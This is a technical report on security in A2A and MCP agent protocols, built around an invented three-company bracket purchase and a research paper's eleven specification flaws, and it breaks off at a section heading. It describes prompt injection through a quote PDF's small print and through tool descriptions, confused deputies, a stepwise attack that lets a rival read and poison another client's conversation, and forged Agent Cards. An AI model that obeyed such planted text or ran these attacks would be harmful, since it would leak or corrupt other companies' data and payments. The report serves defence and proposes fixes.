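# Security of agent-to-agent protocols and multi-agent orchestration frameworks

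## How agents are connected, and what changes when there is more than one

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as produce text. The model reads a request, picks a tool such as a database query or a payment form, reads the result, and repeats these steps until the job ends. Agent-to-agent protocols are shared rules for how one agent finds another, logs in to it and hands it work. Orchestration frameworks are software libraries and servers that developers use to run several agents as one system.

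Semgrep's *A Security Engineer's Guide to the A2A Protocol* (2025), a primer from a code-security company, acknowledges that the industry has no standard definition of "agent". The working definition above is deliberately narrow and requires both a loop and tools. An agent can embarrass its owner, as a program that only answers questions can, but it can also take harmful actions such as spending the owner's money.

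### What the protocols and frameworks do

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. Before MCP, every pairing of an AI application with an outside tool needed its own custom connector, so ten applications and twenty tools could require two hundred connectors. With MCP, each application and each tool implements the protocol once, which makes thirty implementations. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis from Purdue University and the University of Texas at Dallas, describes this as a move from N × M connectors to N + M.

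An MCP server is a program that gives access to a database, a file store or an outside service. The application that hosts the model connects to the server and requests a list of its tools. The server returns a plain-language description of each tool, and the application adds those descriptions to the model's input. When the model picks a tool, the application makes the call and adds the result to the input as well. So text that somebody else wrote reaches the model before its first tool call and again after every call.

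Agent2Agent (A2A) connects one agent to another. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), reduces the protocol to four objects. An Agent Card gives an agent's name, address, skills and login requirements. A Task is the unit of work. A Message carries text, files or structured data between the two agents, and an Artifact is the task's output. A client agent delegates the task to a remote agent. The client sees the remote agent's card and the task's number and status, but not the tools, memory, model or plan the remote agent uses. Vendors can therefore connect their agents without exposing how they work, but the client can't check what happens to the data it sends.

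Lotfi and colleagues see trust as the main difference between the protocols. They treat an MCP server as a subordinate that the host application fully controls, and an A2A agent as an independent peer. That seems right for an MCP server on the company's own machine, but it overstates the host's control over a remote server that another firm operates. Developers also sometimes put a whole agent behind an MCP server, and then the distinction depends mostly on which protocol they used.

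Each protocol began at a single company. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and donated it in December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund within the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that supports Linux and many other open-source projects. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation that June. IBM Research had released a rival, the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), a month before A2A appeared. In August 2025, *ACP Joins Forces with A2A* (Blair and Segal, 2025) announced on behalf of IBM and Google that the ACP team would wind down its own development and contribute to A2A. The first stable A2A specification, version 1.0, was finalized on March 12, 2026. In August 2026, A2A moved into the same foundation as MCP, as Axios first reported in *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

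It is harder to tell how much A2A is used. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back it and gives some examples of live use. Huawei's phone assistant, Celia, hands long-running jobs to agents inside apps, and Tencent is connecting WeChat to the assistants of several phone makers. However, the foundation is promoting its own project, and a company that backs a protocol may not yet run anything important on it. MCP had a head start. When the foundation launched, it reported more than 10,000 published MCP servers.

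Orchestration frameworks such as LangGraph, CrewAI and Langflow run the agents, which neither protocol does. A developer describes the steps of a job and the agents that carry them out, and the framework routes messages between the agents, following either fixed rules or a model's choice of which agent goes next. Many systems have an orchestrator, which is an agent or ordinary program that splits the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. The framework also keeps a shared memory, so that later agents can read what earlier ones found. It saves checkpoints, which are copies of the workflow's state, so that the workflow can resume after a crash or a day's wait for a manager's approval. An attacker who can tamper with that saved state has another way into the system.

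A framework can connect ten agents inside one company without A2A. The protocol is useful when two agents belong to different owners, or when their frameworks have no other protocol in common.

### One purchase, three companies

Suppose a manufacturer needs 2,000 steel brackets and wants thirty days to pay. Its purchasing agent asks a supplier's quoting agent for a price. The supplier doesn't give credit to strangers, so the quoting agent asks a credit-check agent at a third firm whether the manufacturer pays its bills.

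The companies in this example are invented, but the arrangement is not unusual. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* uses a shop's inventory agent to explain how MCP and A2A work together. Lotfi and colleagues call it typical for an orchestrator to query its own company's databases over MCP, then send billing or compliance work to other organisations' agents over A2A. They divide an A2A exchange into six stages: discovery, authentication, initiation, execution, interruption and termination.

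For discovery, the purchasing agent downloads the supplier's Agent Card from a fixed path on the supplier's web domain. The card is public so that new customers can read the login instructions. The supplier writes the card, which lists the quoting agent's skills as short descriptions with tags and sample requests. A digital signature is optional. According to Ghumare's second *A2A v1.0* guide (2026), a signature shows that nobody has altered the card, but the manufacturer must still decide whether to do business with whoever signed it. A2A has no standard directory of agents, so someone at the manufacturer has to enter the supplier's address by hand or choose a catalogue to rely on.

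Next comes the login. The card lists the methods that the supplier accepts. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for A2A's data formats, has five kinds:

- API keys, which are long passwords for programs
- standard HTTP authentication
- OAuth 2.0, a system of limited access tokens
- OpenID Connect, which adds identity to OAuth
- mutual TLS, where both sides present certificates

Whichever method the manufacturer uses, the credential travels with the connection, not inside the message, and covers only that connection. The credit-check agent, two steps away, does not receive it.

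The purchasing agent initiates the exchange with a message requesting 2,000 brackets, delivery within six weeks and thirty days' credit. If the supplier only had to look up a list price, the quoting agent could reply with a single message. This quote depends on a credit check, which takes longer, so the quoting agent opens a task instead. The supplier's server gives the task an identifier. The exchange also gets a context identifier, which groups related messages and tasks into one conversation.

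During execution, the quoting agent queries the supplier's stock database, perhaps over MCP, and then becomes a client itself. It fetches the credit-check agent's card, logs in with the supplier's credential, and starts a second task with its own identifiers. The manufacturer's single request has become a delegation chain of three agents, consisting of two separate A2A exchanges that only the supplier can link. Documentation from MuleSoft, an integration software vendor, shows how an intermediary program tracks such exchanges. The program maps the identifiers it gave its own client to the ones it received from the next agent, and the client never sees the next agent's identifiers.

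Meanwhile, the purchasing agent can track the task by checking its status at intervals, holding a connection open for live updates, or giving the supplier's server a web address to send notices to. By default, the call that sent the first message doesn't return until the task ends or pauses. That's fine for a five-second answer, but Ghumare suspects this default is the cause whenever developers complain that their agents time out.

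Now suppose the credit firm won't release a report without the manufacturer's consent, which starts the interruption stage. The credit-check agent pauses its task in an "authorisation required" state. The quoting agent can't consent for the manufacturer, so it pauses its own task in the same state and passes the request back up the chain to the purchasing agent, which shows it to an employee. A2A has another pause state for missing information, such as a delivery address, and a task can pause and resume any number of times. If the reply to a request includes a password or token, Ghumare advises sending it directly to the agent that needs it over a separate channel, because every agent in the chain can read whatever passes through the chain.

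A task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, and it can't restart afterwards. If it completes, the quote arrives as an artifact. If the manufacturer then decides it wants 3,000 brackets, the purchasing agent opens a new task under the old context identifier, and the quoting agent can continue the conversation. The A2A Project's *Life of a Task*, documentation from before version 1.0, gives a travel example in which one task books a flight to Helsinki and later tasks in the same context book a hotel and a snowmobile trip. The remote agent's operator keeps the conversation after each task ends.

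### Two weaknesses that need only one agent

Prompt injection occurs when someone plants text in material a model reads and the model follows it as an instruction. This works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and no marker reliably shows where the instructions end. In the simplest version of the purchase, the manufacturer has one agent and the supplier emails a quote as a PDF. Someone at the supplier has added an instruction in the small print telling purchasing software to put the supplier on the approved list. A human buyer would dismiss the instruction, but a model may carry it out. An attacker can also put instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads but the user usually doesn't.

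A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. The term is much older than language models. In the PDF case, the purchasing agent is the deputy. It has access to the list of approved suppliers and the supplier doesn't, but the supplier's text tricks the agent into using that access on the supplier's behalf. No password was stolen, and the logs show a valid login and a permitted action, so checking either one reveals nothing wrong.

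The PDF attack involves both prompt injection and a confused deputy, but either can occur without the other. Prompt injection steers a model, and it achieves little against an agent that has no privileges useful to the attacker. Any program that acts on other people's requests with its own access rights can be a confused deputy, even if it contains no language model.

Both weaknesses can exist with only one agent. An account of multi-agent systems that covered almost only prompt injection could therefore be alarming without helping a company judge whether connecting its agents to other agents had increased its risk.

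### The same purchase with one agent

The baseline is a single-agent deployment, in which one operator runs one model and its tools under one set of credentials. In the bracket example, the manufacturer's agent would read the supplier's price list and fill in a quote form on the supplier's website. The supplier's ordinary software would order the credit report through a conventional interface, with no model involved. The three-agent version has several features that this baseline lacks.

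The most obvious change is that there are now several identities. With one agent, whoever reads the manufacturer's logs knows whose software acted and whom to contact about it. With three, there are three operators, and the credit firm can tell from the login that the supplier's agent is calling, but not on whose behalf. AGNTCY is an open-source project that builds infrastructure for agents. Its *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) says that an agent in this position should prove cryptographically who created it, which organisation it represents, and what it may do right now for this particular task. Another system should be able to check the proof without relying on a shared central issuer. Inside a single company, an administrator can settle most of this by creating a user account.

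Messages from peers are also new. In the baseline, outside text arrives as a document or a tool result, and the developer can at least label it that way. A message from another agent arrives as a request for work. A2A has two usable labels for the sender of a message. Google Cloud defines "user" as anything the client sends to the server and "agent" as anything the server sends back. So when the purchasing agent writes to the quoting agent, its message carries the same label as a human customer's would, and the supplier's developers can't tell from the label whether a person or a program sent it. How the supplier's model interprets the message depends on how those developers pass it on.

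Each party stores its own state. The manufacturer's framework keeps checkpoints, while the supplier's and credit firm's servers each keep a separate task and conversation. A single server may also have more than one store. The A2A server from Pydantic, a maker of Python development tools, saves tasks in the protocol's format and conversation context separately, in whatever format suits the agent. MuleSoft's broker can add the earlier conversation to each new task when a caller reuses a context identifier, so the agent appears to remember the caller. MuleSoft allows this only with a login policy that ties each caller to a stable identity. That precaution is sensible and can't be assumed, since Lotfi and colleagues found that A2A leaves security gaps even when every party follows it exactly.

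Because state is stored in three systems, the manufacturer can inspect or delete only its own share of what they hold about its finances. The split also makes faults harder to find. Ghumare reports that developers complain about this, because one request can pass from an agent to another company's agent and then to a set of MCP servers, and each layer keeps separate records.

The code also comes from more places. Even a single agent depends on outsiders, who wrote the model, the framework and probably most of the MCP servers. Three agents have three sets of outside code, and the manufacturer can examine only one of them. It doesn't know which model the supplier runs or when the supplier last installed a security update. Even A2A's own libraries, which cover six programming languages, adopt new versions of the protocol at different times. The JavaScript library reached version 1.0 four months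 after the specification froze, so agents on different versions have to work together in the meantime.

To tell whether a risk comes from having several agents or from having any agent at all, we can imagine one agent and some ordinary software doing the same job, and check whether the risk disappears, shrinks or stays. The risk from the small print in the supplier's PDF stays, because a lone agent reads PDFs too. Using one agent removes the risk that a request for consent will pass up a chain of agents with no sign of who first made it. The risk of someone stealing a saved conversation shrinks. The manufacturer's agent still keeps a history, but it is in one place and one administrator is responsible for it.

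The answer depends on what replaces the missing agents. Something still has to price the brackets, and if a web form takes over from the quoting agent, the form can have vulnerabilities too. Web developers have decades of practice in fixing that kind of vulnerability, so the problem will often shrink, but not disappear.

Using more than one agent can also make a system safer. Suppose the manufacturer ran one agent to read quotes and another to pay invoices. If it merged them, the agent that reads strangers' PDFs could also move money, so an instruction injected into a PDF could trigger a payment. Keeping the agents separate protects against this, provided that the paying agent doesn't simply do whatever the reading agent asks.

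## The A2A specification: what it leaves unprotected

Lotfi and colleagues looked for security flaws in version 1.0.0 of the A2A specification itself. They assumed that every program follows the specification perfectly and asked what an attacker could still do. Any flaw found this way could appear in every faithful implementation, so one vendor's update wouldn't remove it for everyone else. Most security flaws are instead mistakes in one program, which its maker can fix with an update.

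In internet standards, a program has to obey a MUST rule, can depart from a SHOULD rule only for a good reason, and can ignore a MAY rule. Many of A2A's protections are only SHOULD or MAY rules, so attacks on a system that leaves them out would be easy to find. Lotfi and colleagues excluded such attacks by assuming that every optional protection was switched on, including signatures on Agent Cards. The attacker in their analysis has a valid login, can't break encryption, and sends only messages that the protocol allows. It may be a client, a remote agent, or an agent in the middle of a delegation chain.

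### From a written specification to eleven flaws

The researchers first turned the specification into a state machine, which lists the states a system can be in and the events that move it between them. An A2A task, for example, moves from "working" to "authorisation required" when the agent needs a permission, and back when it gets one. A researcher can then trace a path from the attacker's login to something the attacker shouldn't reach, and check whether any rule blocks a step on that path.

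Claude, Anthropic's language model, did most of the extraction. One pass collected definitions, such as the possible states of a task. A separate pass collected every sentence with a keyword that indicates a requirement level, such as MUST or SHOULD. Claude wrote each result as a structured record with a starting state, a condition, a trigger and a resulting state. For instance, A2A requires agents to reject messages whose context identifier doesn't match their task identifier. In the state machine, that rule becomes a condition on accepting the message. Claude then checked the records against the original text, and people reviewed the output before the next stage began.

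This produced 929 statements, of which only 283 described states or changes of state. The rest covered matters such as which fields an object needs. Merging duplicates left a state machine with 37 states and 76 transitions.

The tool then searched the state machine for weak points, such as a sensitive step with no permission check. A candidate counted as a flaw only if the attack followed a valid path, violated a security goal stated in the specification, and broke no rule of any strength. Five runs produced 17 candidates. A second automated step tried to disprove them and accepted 16. The paper's first three authors reviewed the 16 by hand and confirmed 11. One of the other five was a duplicate, and existing rules prevented the remaining four.

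The automated check removed one bad candidate and let four through, so people did most of the filtering. The reviewers also wrote the tool, and the paper, a preprint from September 2026, reports no outside review of the 11 findings.

For comparison, Lotfi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the specification without a state machine and asked it for attacks. Two runs produced nine candidates, and the checking step rejected all of them, mostly because the model had missed a rule that prohibited the attack. This suggests the state machine helps, but two runs are a small sample, and four of the tool's own candidates failed for the same reason.

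The state machine may also be incomplete. The researchers tested their method on 14 other protocols with known correct state machines. It recovered 104 of 108 states but only 210 of 297 transitions, even when a second model matched elements that had different names but the same meaning. A2A has no known correct state machine to compare against. If the method missed a similar share of A2A's transitions, it couldn't have found flaws that depend on them.

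The paper's headline accuracy figures are a precision of 73.3% and an F1 score of 84.6%. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, in this case 11 of 15 after removing the duplicate. Recall is the share of all real flaws that the tool found. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Lotfi and colleagues don't state the recall, but their two figures imply that it was 100%. They apparently counted only flaws among the tool's own candidates, since nobody has a complete list of A2A's flaws to measure against. The automated check correctly rejected one of the 17 candidates, so it lost no real flaws from that set. If A2A had nine more flaws that the tool never proposed, recall would be 11 out of 20, or 55%, and the F1 score would fall to about 63%. It is safer to treat the 11 findings as a minimum.

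A full run of the method costs about $41 in model fees, and a person took 15 minutes or less to verify each finding. Lotfi and colleagues have released the code, so the A2A project or an attacker could run it on every new version of the specification.

### Entering another client's conversation

Suppose a rival of the manufacturer also buys from the bracket supplier and has its own login to the quoting agent. The manufacturer has been negotiating with the same agent, and the supplier's server has stored the conversation, including the quantity, price and request for thirty days' credit.

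When the manufacturer changed its order to 3,000 brackets, it relied on a rule in the A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* that lets a client start a new task in an existing conversation by sending the context identifier without a task identifier. The specification has no rule about who owns that conversation. According to Lotfi and colleagues, a task belongs to the client that created it, but a context has no owner.

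The attack they describe would go like this:

1. The rival logs in to the quoting agent under its own name.
2. It sends a message with the manufacturer's context identifier and no task identifier, and asks for a summary of the terms so far.
3. The server checks that the two identifiers don't conflict. With only one identifier in the message, they can't, so the check passes.
4. The server opens a task that belongs to the rival, inside the manufacturer's conversation.
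5. The model reads the conversation history and answers the question.

The rival couldn't get this information by asking for the manufacturer's tasks, because a server must list only the tasks a client is allowed to see, even when the client searches by context identifier. The information leaks through the model instead, because the server puts the whole conversation into the model's input and A2A's labels don't show that two companies wrote the client's side of it.

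The rival's messages also stay in the history, where they can affect later exchanges. The rival could write that a twelve-week delivery time is now acceptable. When the manufacturer returns to place the order, the quoting agent may rely on that statement, and the manufacturer has no reason to suspect that anyone else has been in the conversation.

Lotfi and colleagues propose that the server tie each context to the login that created it and reject anyone else with an authorisation error. The owner could still explicitly give others access, which matters because two agents from the same company may have good reason to share a conversation.

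#### How would the rival get the identifier?

The attack works only if the rival knows a valid context identifier. The examples in the specification use long random identifiers, which nobody could realistically guess. But its rules on context identifiers don't require them to be random, and a server may accept one that the client made up. The specification discourages clients from supplying their own unless they know how the server will process them. A manufacturer that used its purchase order numbers as identifiers anyway would make the attack much easier.

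A random identifier can also leak. The specification requires companies to treat passwords, keys and tokens as secrets, but it has no such rule for context identifiers. These identifiers appear in replies, in notices that the server sends to a client's web address, and in the addresses of some requests, which web servers commonly log. Ghumare advises developers to label their monitoring records with task and context identifiers. This helps them find faults, but it also exposes the identifiers to everyone who can read the records. An attacker is therefore more likely to get an identifier from a contractor with access to the supplier's logs than by guessing it.

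#### Does the specification really allow this?

Lotfi and colleagues say that A2A's authorisation requirements cover only operations on tasks. The wording seems broader in an unofficial copy of the version 1.0 specification from June 2026, where section 13.1 requires servers to check authorisation on every request and covers operations that access "tasks and other resources". AGNTCY also reads the section as requiring a check on every operation. Sending a message is an operation, and a stored conversation is arguably a resource. On this reading, a server that let the rival in would break that requirement, and the finding would fail the researchers' own test.

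But the same section lets each agent's developers decide who may access what, and its specific examples are all about tasks. A developer could check that the rival is a registered customer, let the message through, and believe that the server complies. So the finding is weaker but still holds. The specification requires a check but doesn't define who owns a conversation, so the check may not protect anything.

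The researchers decided in advance to count cases like this, where the specification vaguely leaves a matter to implementers, as gaps rather than deliberate choices. They also wrote a formal model of context ownership and checked it with Alloy, a program that searches for situations in which a rule fails. Alloy found a counterexample under the existing protections and none after they added ownership. This shows that the fix works in the model, but it doesn't settle what Section 13.1 means, because the model depends on the researchers' interpretation of the existing rules.

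Developers can close the gap without waiting for a new specification. MuleSoft's *Using A2A Protocol in Agent Networks* describes a product whose login policy does this. The manufacturer would have to ask whether its supplier's server has a similar check, since the specification only recommends that agents document their access rules.

The flaw doesn't require a second agent, since a single customer-service agent that serves many companies could have it too. The risk would shrink if the manufacturer used a single agent, because no outsider would share that agent's memory.

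### Losing the user's identity after the first hop

A2A authentication covers only one connection, and messages have no standard field identifying the person or company that started a chain of requests between agents. Authenticating each connection is enough when two agents deal directly with each other, but not when a request for authorisation passes up a longer chain.

Suppose the credit firm wants to see the manufacturer's bank account before it writes a report, and an attacker has taken control of the supplier's quoting agent. The credit-check agent's request for access passes up the chain to an employee in the manufacturer's accounts department, who sees it as a request from the company's own software. The protocol gives the employee no way to verify that the credit firm made the request or to find out how many agents it passed through.

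The bank has the same problem. It can confirm that the employee is allowed to grant access, but the protocol doesn't identify the agent that will use that access. If the bank's access token passes back through the chain of agents, the quoting agent can keep a copy and use it for something the employee never approved. It could collect tokens from other customers in the same way.

The specification does have precautions against this. If the parties agree to send a credential through the chain instead of over a separate channel, they should restrict it so that only the requesting agent can use it. Lotfi and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably follow this advice in a long chain, because the protocol never identifies the requesting agent. This is the most convincing part of the finding, because one of A2A's safeguards depends on information that A2A doesn't supply.

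An agent that pauses for authorisation must normally include a message explaining what it needs, so the claim that the request reaches the purchasing agent with no information about who triggered it is overstated. The credit firm could use the message to name itself and link to its own consent page, where the employee could check the web address. But the message is ordinary text, and the quoting agent writes the version that the purchasing agent receives, so a hostile quoting agent could change the name and replace the link.

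The proposed fix is a signed record of who started the chain and which agents it passed through. Every authorisation request would have to include this record, and the resulting credential would work only for the intended agent. The proposal would put this rule in A2A itself because the record is useful only if every agent in the chain supports it. A draft at the IETF, which sets many internet standards, describes one possible format for the record and would adapt an existing token system to A2A.

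In the meantime, developers have to find their own place for this information. In a system described by Microsoft (2026), a coordinator agent routes requests to specialist agents, and details such as a user ID go in the message's metadata. The ID helps a specialist agent find the right customer's records, but it doesn't prove who the customer is, because any agent that writes a message can put any ID in its metadata.

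Ordinary programs that call other programs can also lose track of the original user, and the token system behind the IETF draft was designed for such programs. Their developers usually decide in advance which program calls which, but an agent may choose its next partner while it works, and that partner may belong to a company the user has never heard of. This particular risk doesn't arise with a single agent, because there is no chain.

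### Skills that nobody has verified

Now suppose the supplier has no regular credit firm, and its quoting agent picks one from an online catalogue by comparing the skills listed on Agent Cards. The specification's sample card, for a route planner, lists a skill called "Traffic-Aware Route Optimizer" that supposedly accounts for live traffic and road closures, but an agent with no traffic data could publish the same description.

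Ghumare points out that A2A doesn't define what a skill means. To match a task to an agent, a developer has to write routing rules or ask a model to choose. If a model chooses, the agent with the most persuasive description may get the work.

An attacker could publish a card that offers fast business credit reports. The quoting agent selects it, logs in, and sends the manufacturer's name, registration number and order details. The attacker keeps the data and returns an invented report. Every message follows the protocol, and the task ends as "completed". The supplier might then refuse a reliable customer or give credit to an unreliable one, and any agent that later uses the report has no sign that it is false.

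Lotfi and colleagues suggest that a third party vouch for an agent's skills by signing a statement that connects each skill to a particular agent and key for a limited period. The client would decide in advance which third parties it trusts, and would check the statement before sending sensitive work. They acknowledge that this wouldn't guarantee how the agent behaves once it is running. The operator of a credit-check agent could replace the model after an auditor had tested it. Somebody would also have to run the auditing service and decide what counts as a competent credit check, which is harder than adding a field to the card.

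Whether this is a flaw in A2A is debatable. Web standards don't check that an online shop has the goods it advertises, and few people would call that a vulnerability in the web. Companies deal with the problem through contracts and references. If someone at the supplier has already chosen a credit bureau and entered its address, the false card is never considered.

The finding is more serious when software chooses an unknown party and sends it confidential data without anyone's approval. In the single-agent version of the purchase, the supplier's software orders its reports from a bureau that a person selected. The bureau could still do bad work, but the risk is smaller, mostly because a person controls the choice. A company with many agents could also keep a person in charge of that choice.

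### What a signed Agent Card proves

To digitally sign an Agent Card, the publisher first puts the card into a fixed format, so that differences in spacing or field order don't affect the result. It then computes a signature from the text using a private key that only the publisher should have. A client puts its own copy into the same format and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed even one character of the signed content.

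Checking the signature stops an attacker from altering a signed card unnoticed. Ghumare mentions one such attack, where a false card copies a trusted one and changes only the address where clients send their work. A signature is most useful when the client gets the card from a catalogue or a stored copy, because a client that downloads it from the supplier's own website over an encrypted connection already knows which domain it came from.

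Lotfi and colleagues say that a signature confirms who published the card, which is a stronger claim than Ghumare's. Which description is right depends on how the client obtained the public key. If the supplier's staff gave the manufacturer the key when the two companies signed their contract, a valid signature shows that the supplier published the card, as long as nobody has stolen the private key. But the specification allows the signature to include a web address for the public key. An attacker can copy the card, change its contents, sign it with a new key and supply the address of that key. The signature is then valid, but it shows only that the attacker signed the card.

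The paper lists this gap in key trust as a separate finding. A client can protect itself by keeping its own list of trusted keys, which the specification permits but doesn't require.

Clients should verify at least one signature before trusting a card, but neither signing nor verification is mandatory. Ghumare calls an unsigned card just "a suggestion" and recommends signature checking to any team that has time for only one security improvement this quarter. The Python and JavaScript libraries for A2A already include the necessary functions, so most of the remaining work is deciding which keys to trust.

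Even when the key is trusted, a signature doesn't show whether the card is true. A dishonest credit firm can sign a card containing false claims, and the signature will show only that the firm made them. That gives its customers evidence for a complaint afterwards, but it doesn't help the quoting agent decide whether to send the data.

### The other eight findings

The paper describes three attacks in full. It lists the other eight findings in one line each, giving a name, a type of harm and the relevant parts of the specification. The explanations below are plain-language interpretations of those one-line entries.

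| Finding | Stage | What the specification leaves open | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key trust gap | Discovery | A card can supply the address of the key used to verify it | Impersonation |
| Updates after revocation | Execution | A live connection may keep delivering updates after a client loses its access | Data leak |
| Unprotected result pieces | Execution | A result can arrive in several pieces, with no check that they are complete and unaltered | Altered results |
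| Simultaneous requests | Execution | A task can change between the server's check and the action that depends on it | Altered data, excess privileges |
| Unverified notification address | Execution | A client doesn't have to prove that it controls the web address it registers for notices | Data leak, unwanted traffic to a third party |
| Expanding authorisation | Interruption | A permission can end up broader than the task required | Excess privileges |
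| Circular delegation | Interruption | Agents can end up waiting for one another in a loop | Stalled tasks |
| No time limit on pauses | Interruption | A paused task can wait forever | Stalled tasks, wasted resources |

Four of the 11 findings, including the loss of identity, concern interruption, although it is the smallest of the six stages in the researchers' state machine. Interruption is also where A2A differs most from an ordinary web request, because a task can stop halfway, wait for a person in another company and then continue with new permissions. Lotfi and colleagues suggest looking for attacks in stages where a few statements in the specification create many transitions. This may not be a reliable guide, because authentication, their main example of such a stage, produced none of the 11 findings.

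Several of the flaws in the table would remain in a system with a single agent, because conventional web services also send live updates, deliver notices to web addresses and handle simultaneous requests. The supplier's developers would still have to deal with these flaws if they replaced the quoting agent with a web form and an ordinary order system. But circular delegation requires agents that delegate to one another.

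### How the findings apply to real systems

Lotfi and colleagues analysed the specification but didn't try the attacks on any A2A servers. They leave building a test system that could reproduce each finding to future work. It is therefore unknown how many existing servers would let the rival into the manufacturer's conversation. Some developers may already have prevented the attack by tying conversations to logins out of habit.

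*Safeguarding AI Agents*, a guide from the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, describes A2A as designed for secure interactions and instead attributes the main risks to how companies implement and use it. The guide credits a coordination team at Google, which created A2A, so it isn't a fully independent defence of the protocol. The guide is right that a careful implementation can prevent the rival's attack. The loss of identity is harder to blame on implementers, because the supplier can't fix it unless the manufacturer and the credit firm cooperate.

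The researchers reported two findings, context injection and identity loss, to the A2A project's maintainers, along with proposed fixes. They say the project's Technical Steering Committee is working with them on changes to the specification, but they don't disclose its response, so it isn't clear whether the committee accepts their reading of Section 13.1 or plans to adopt either fix. A strict ownership rule could break existing systems in which several clients share a conversation, and the researchers haven't yet assessed whether their fixes are compatible with A2A's official libraries.

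Ghumare, who read the specification on August 17, 2026, describes two limits on requests for authorisation. A pause for authorisation doesn't by itself permit anything, and an agent shouldn't assume that a credential obtained during one pause also covers later messages in the same task. Neither limit appears in the corresponding section of the June copy, so the maintainers probably added them later, although the copy is unofficial and may not match the official text exactly. The limits could reduce the risk of expanding authorisation, but they wouldn't give a conversation an owner or let the accounts department see who asked for access to the bank account.

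## Carrying a user's authority through a chain of agents

Lotfi and colleagues found identity loss in A2A, so the companies in the bracket purchase need another way to show the bank whose authority an agent is using.

In the earlier case, an attacker controls the quoting agent, and a credit firm wants the manufacturer's payment history from the bank. The attacker's options depend on which credentials the agents use.

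### Three simple practices

The quickest arrangement to set up is a shared service account, an account for programs instead of people. The manufacturer opens one at the bank and gives its API key to all three agents. The attacker copies the key from the quoting agent's settings and can then do anything the account allows, even when no purchase is under way. The bank's log lists every request under the same account name, so nobody can tell which agent made it. To shut the attacker out, the manufacturer has to replace the key, which also cuts off the other two agents.

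The agents could instead forward the user's access token, a string that a service issues after a login and then accepts in place of the password. For example, a clerk in the manufacturer's accounts department logs in to the bank, and each agent passes the clerk's token to the next. An ordinary "bearer" token works for anyone who holds it, so until it expires the attacker can do whatever the clerk can, including making payments if the clerk can make them, and the bank will log those actions as the clerk's.

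*Back to the Future*, a post from NIST, the US standards agency, reports that people now commonly give agents their personal or company credentials, and warns that this makes it hard to prove who carried out a financial transaction. A2A once allowed something similar. Red Hat's August 2025 guide to the protocol, which predates version 1.0, describes clients putting credentials for a third-party service in the message body, where the receiving agent can read them.

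If each agent has its own identity, the attacker gets only the quoting agent's access, and the bank can disable that agent alone. But the bank still doesn't know whom an agent is working for. The credit-check agent may serve hundreds of firms, and if the bank recognises only the agent, it has to give it standing access to all of their accounts. The attacker could then have the quoting agent request a rival's payment history, and the credit-check agent would be a confused deputy, using its own access on behalf of someone who has no right to the data. NIST therefore recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials and binding them to the user or system that operates it.

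A single agent with a leaked API key is just as dangerous as a chain of agents that shares one. But giving an agent its own identity helps much more in a single-agent deployment, because the agent works for only one company and the bank can set its access accordingly.

### Exchanging one token for another

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a way to put the user and the agent in the same token. Their document is an IETF standard, usually known as RFC 8693. An agent sends a token it already has to an authorisation server, the program that issues tokens, and gets back a new one for the next step. The new token can contain:

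- a subject, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts
- an actor, the agent that is using the token
- an audience, the service that should accept it
- a scope, the actions it permits
- an expiry time

Suppose that all three companies and the bank accept tokens from the same authorisation server. The purchase could then go like this:

1. The clerk logs in and approves the request. The purchasing agent sends the server the clerk's token and its own, and gets token A, which it presents to the quoting agent.
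2. The quoting agent sends the server token A and its own token, and gets token B, which it presents to the credit-check agent.
3. The credit-check agent exchanges token B in the same way for token C, which it presents to the bank.

| Token | Subject | Current actor | Earlier actors | Audience | Scope | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Clerk | Purchasing agent | None | Quoting agent | Request quote, check credit, read payment history | 30 minutes |
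| B | Clerk | Quoting agent | Purchasing agent | Credit-check agent | Check credit, read payment history | 10 minutes |
| C | Clerk | Credit-check agent | Quoting agent, purchasing agent | Bank | Read payment history | 1 minute |

The scopes and lifetimes are invented. The RFC allows but doesn't require a server to narrow the scope at each step. The tokens in its own examples last between one minute and one hour.

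The attacker now has tokens A and B. The bank accepts neither, but the credit-check agent accepts token B for ten minutes, so the attacker can order a credit report on the manufacturer and read it. This leak is much smaller than access to everything the clerk can do.

This protection depends on how the authorisation server is set up. The attacker could ask it to exchange token A for one that works at the bank, so the server needs a rule for refusing. It should also make agents log in before exchanging tokens. The RFC leaves that choice to whoever deploys the server, but Jones and colleagues warn that without a login, anyone with a stolen token can trade it for others. An optional "may_act" field in a token can also name the party allowed to act for its subject, so that the server can refuse everyone else.

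An agent can also leave its own token out of the request. The server may then issue a token with the clerk as its subject and no actor, which the RFC calls impersonation. The bank then cannot tell the agent from the clerk. Because the RFC allows this, a company that buys a product with "token exchange" should ask whether the tokens name the agent.

If the manufacturer cancels the clerk's original token, tokens A, B and C may keep working, because an exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. Some servers may add such a link, but otherwise the companies have to rely on short token lifetimes.

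#### What the bank can do with the earlier actors

Token C contains the whole chain. The credit-check agent's entry contains the quoting agent's entry, which in turn contains the purchasing agent's. The bank might seem able to use this list to reject requests that came through a company it distrusts.

The RFC forbids that. A service deciding whether to grant access must consider only the token's main fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". So even if the bank has heard that an attacker controls the quoting agent, it may not reject token C because that agent is in the list. The bank can use the list afterwards to investigate what happened.

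The authorisation server can refuse earlier, when the quoting agent itself asks for token B, but only if the server has learned of the attack by then.

Jones and colleagues don't give a reason for the rule, but caution is reasonable. The RFC doesn't require each agent to sign its own entry, so the bank has only the issuing server's record of the earlier steps. Three companies would probably run three servers, each copying the history from the one before, so a careless or dishonest server could leave an agent out.

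### Which thefts can a token survive?

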